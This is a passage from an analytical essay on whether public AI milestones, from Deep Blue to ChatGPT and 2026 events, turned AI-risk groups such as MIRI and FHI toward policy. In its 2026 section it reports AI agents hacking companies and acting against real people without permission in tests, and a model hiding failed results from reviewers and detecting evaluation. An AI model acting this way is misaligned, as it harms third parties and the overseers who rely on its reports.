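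The list is limited evidence. It includes Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on biological risks, and Michael Osborne, who was known for estimating how many jobs machines might take over. Sandberg also gives few dates. At least one invitation came soon after AlphaGo, since Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the Commons inquiry on robotics and AI in 2016. But Sandberg says that FHI's policy work and its impact grew mainly in the years just before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the institute was at its largest. By then it had a governance team and a large grant to fund it, and an institute with more policy staff will get more invitations. The policy turn could therefore be part of the reason officials paid more attention.

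Officials also sought advice on dangers unrelated to games or neural networks. Finland's foreign ministry held a workshop on existential risk with the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that worked with FHI, and FHI also took part. The report that followed in early 2017 covered diplomacy and existential risk in general. The first outside event that Sandberg credits with increasing government interest is the pandemic, which he says made global risks far more prominent to decision-makers.

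There is little sign that any of these invitations changed what the groups worked on. MIRI answered the White House's request for comments in July 2016, and the priorities it announced in August were almost entirely technical. Bostrom had proposed the Oxford-Cambridge centre months before speaking at the UN. In both cases the organisation had already chosen its work and used the opportunity to explain it.

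China's national plan is the main exception. It gave FHI's researchers a new subject, Chinese AI strategy, which was one of their main lines of work by 2018. Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme, told Creighton that they wanted to understand China's ambition to become an AI superpower and what people there thought about safety and cooperation. If Lee Sedol's defeat contributed to the plan, AlphaGo indirectly influenced which questions the groups studied, but they had already decided to work on policy.

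The programme was also not ready to tell governments what to do. In August 2018, more than two years after the match in Seoul, Leung said it did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", because too much about the problem was uncertain. South Korea had found 1 trillion won within two days of the match partly because its ministries already knew what they wanted to spend it on. The AI-risk groups had spent years explaining why governments should worry about AI, but an official who agreed with them in 2016 would have had few specific proposals to adopt.

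## Comparison with other public AI events, from Deep Blue to 2026

If visible AI results generally turn AI-risk groups toward policy, other famous results should have had the effect that people credit to AlphaGo. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and Watson's quiz victory in 2011 had no such effect. ChatGPT helped change one group's direction in 2023, when MIRI stopped putting technical research first after a decade of doing so. But MIRI attributed the change mainly to losing hope in technical work and to officials' new willingness to listen.

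### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. None of the five AI-risk groups existed yet, and the oldest, MIRI, opened three years later. According to MIRI (2024), its founders at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and it turned to safety only around 2003.

Deep Blue's victory can't show whether a milestone moves AI-risk groups toward policy, because no such groups existed at the time. At most, it shows that a famous machine victory doesn't quickly lead people to form them. Even Allan Dafoe, who followed Kasparov's matches as a student, began working on AI only after AlphaGo.

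Watson is a better test because MIRI and FHI both existed when the IBM program won in February 2011, and people close to them were writing about AI arms races. Yet neither group built a policy team. FHI's next two AI hires were technical researchers. MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning, then chose to focus on mathematics in 2013. South Korea's government did respond to Watson, with its Exobrain project.

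A defender of the milestone explanation could object that Watson didn't use deep learning and impressed the public more than it impressed AI researchers. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers left it off their 2016 list of notable progress for much the same reason. The objection is fair, but if only results that impress researchers can turn the groups toward policy, public fame matters much less, and the 2012 ImageNet result becomes a better candidate than AlphaGo.

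### ChatGPT and the response of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT. Several groups were ready to respond, and some had been working on policy for years.

In its 2015 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked only for research. In March 2023, its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also published policy recommendations. Later in March, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs.

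The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote a one-sentence statement that almost any worried expert could sign, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no leaders from Meta. Demis Hassabis and David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, also signed, though they had issued no such warning when AlphaGo won in 2016.

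The British government responded within months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street in 2023, and later recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In September, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the United Nations that a coming summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines" (LBC, *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, 2023). Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November and announced a government institute to test advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. The 30 countries that attended also commissioned an international report on AI safety, according to the House of Lords Library.

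This was much closer to what the AI-risk groups wanted than South Korea's investment plan of 2016. Sunak (2023) described himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, so hostility to it wasn't what made ministers receptive. Some of the people the government now needed had also gained their training through the policy turn of the 2010s. Jade Leung, who had said in 2018 that FHI's governance programme lacked firm recommendations, was chief technology officer of the government's institute and an adviser to the prime minister by May 2026.

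### Why MIRI moved to policy

FLI was already working on policy before ChatGPT, so its letter was more an increase in activity than a change of direction. MIRI, however, changed direction. It had chosen technical research in 2013 and again after AlphaGo, but during 2023 it adopted the goal of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until governments were willing to go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. MIRI (2024) gave its objective as convincing major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

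MIRI began losing hope in technical research before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining why it thought the situation was so bad. By the time ChatGPT was released, MIRI had abandoned its old plan but had not found a new one.

ChatGPT and the events that followed made policy look like a possible plan. MIRI thought ChatGPT had helped shift the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as reasonable to discuss. The public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and MIRI thought Hinton's and Bengio's public statements had been pivotal. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck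 Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon wouldn't have predicted that level of interest at the start of the year.

The technology also affected MIRI's thinking directly, but less. GPT-4 and the model behind the first ChatGPT impressed some staff more than they had expected, and made them more worried that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. But MIRI already expected general AI soon. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years.

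MIRI's timelines also shortened after AlphaGo, but it responded then with more technical research. By the time it turned to policy, its main research programme had failed and officials had become more willing to listen. This suggests that a visible result can turn a group toward policy by making officials more receptive, even if shorter timelines alone don't.

MIRI gave its account within about a year, so hindsight is less likely to have distorted it than most. The account is slightly flattering, because MIRI credits some of its new hope to the success of its own communications. But MIRI also admitted that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity and that it was choosing them because its other options looked worse. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and expected more from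 influencing AI companies and building agreement among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI was also preparing for the next event, which might open what Kingdon calls a policy window. It argued that even if officials rejected a halt now, early policy work could be useful later if a serious AI disaster short of extinction alarmed them.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. By that December, it had a communications team and a technical governance team, did some work in Washington, and was doing much less alignment research. These changes came within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

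### The events of 2026

By 2026 the AI-risk groups had already turned to policy, so that year's events are more useful for studying how governments react than how the groups do. Impressive results and alarming incidents came close together, so we can see which of them officials mentioned.

The capability results included OpenAI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in October, which were far greater intellectual achievements than winning a board game. Cawley (2026), in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, reported that experts were concerned the solutions might cause serious problems in the long run.

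The incidents had begun in July. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that Anthropic's models had also hacked companies during internal tests. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own work. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off, and in 10 runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

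*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of the US Congress responded to these incidents by demanding urgent action to understand them and prevent more. Politicians also responded to staff warnings. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the former British minister Darren Jones called for a new international treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

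Before the October proofs, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to seek common international rules. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes a September speech at the UN in which he called for a single set of global principles for frontier AI. The proofs therefore didn't start this effort, though they could have added urgency.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In the accompanying statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also cited conversations with the AI Security Institute and company leaders, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had apparently made possible. He did not mention the mathematical proofs, the break-ins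 during tests or the resignations there.

Burnham also told the committee that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

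*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter's evidence on capabilities included Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The letter also described worrying behaviour in tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that it was being tested.

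So officials responded to what AI could do as well as to what had gone wrong, but the capabilities they responded to threatened something they were responsible for. In April, the ministers' open letter *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned businesses that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. The letter followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US government said AI companies' discoveries affected the security of some encryption now in use.

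A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't pose that kind of threat to a minister. AlphaGo mostly didn't either, except in South Korea, where the president saw it as a warning about the country's industries. But if officials don't mention an event in a statement, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them. The proofs may have worried the advisers and company leaders whom Burnham consulted, and Burnham told the committee that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months".

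Earlier decisions also shaped the British response. Burnham credited Sunak with creating the institute whose warning he was now quoting, so the reaction to ChatGPT helped produce the reaction of 2026. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, said Burnham's principles (control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use) echoed a parliamentary report published two weeks earlier. Campaigners had wanted much more. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* argued for regulating AI that outperforms people, and its author had signed a call for an international ban. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* later urged Burnham's government to adopt one.

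The same events did not make every government receptive. In September President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the United States spends about $10 million a year on its equivalent of the British institute, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its own.

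### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions under which a visible AI result might lead to policy work on catastrophic risk: many people use the technology, an existing group has proposals, a government is receptive to concerns about the risk, and the harm is visible.

| Event | Broad public use | Group with proposals | Receptive government | Visible harm | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
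| Deep Blue, 1997 | No | No | No sign of one | No | None existed |
| Watson, 2011 | No | Arguments, but few proposals | Interested in industry | No | MIRI chose mathematics |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | No | Funded centres, but few proposals | Mostly interested in industry | No | FHI expanded policy work; MIRI stayed technical |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially Britain | Limited | MIRI moved to policy |
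| Events of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Britain yes, United States much less | Yes | Had already turned |

AlphaGo seems more like Watson than like ChatGPT. People could watch it play but couldn't use it, and it harmed nobody. Most governments that took an interest wanted to catch up with competitors. The main difference from Watson was that FHI and CSER had already won money for policy research by the time AlphaGo appeared, which made it easier for someone alarmed about AI, like Dafoe, to get a job working on the problem.

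Visible harm doesn't seem to be necessary, since in 2023 MIRI changed direction and Britain held a summit although AI had caused no disaster. The Watson case shows that having a group with arguments isn't sufficient. Of the four conditions, a receptive government is best supported by the evidence, because MIRI gave it as a reason for changing direction.

Public use is a more speculative explanation. Someone who has talked with ChatGPT probably needs less theory to imagine a machine that outthinks people than someone who has watched a game of Go. But in ChatGPT's case, famous scientists and company heads also warned publicly that AI might cause extinction, and Sunak heard from three of those company heads in person. Their warnings could have mattered more than the millions of users.

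These five cases can't distinguish between these possibilities. If general arguments count as proposals and a government interested only in industry doesn't count as receptive, the cases cover only four of the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no conditions. With the same coding, public use and a receptive government are either both present or both absent in every case, so there is no way to tell which mattered.

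The events also overlap. GPT-4, the open letters and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio all came within about six months of ChatGPT, just as AlphaGo came soon after *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference. The cases are not independent either, because the groups that responded to ChatGPT had spent years building up staff and contacts. If AlphaGo helped them do that, part of ChatGPT's effect is due to AlphaGo.

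Choosing the conditions after seeing the results is also unreliable. Anything that was true in 2023 but not in 2016 would appear to explain MIRI's move, including AI-risk groups' greater wealth and recent memories of a pandemic. A fairer test would fix the conditions first and then apply them to events that played no part in choosing them, such as AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures in 2020. Burnham's plan offers another test. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Public use, prepared proposals and visible harm are all present now, so a refusal by the United States to sign would suggest these three conditions aren't enough to make a government receptive.
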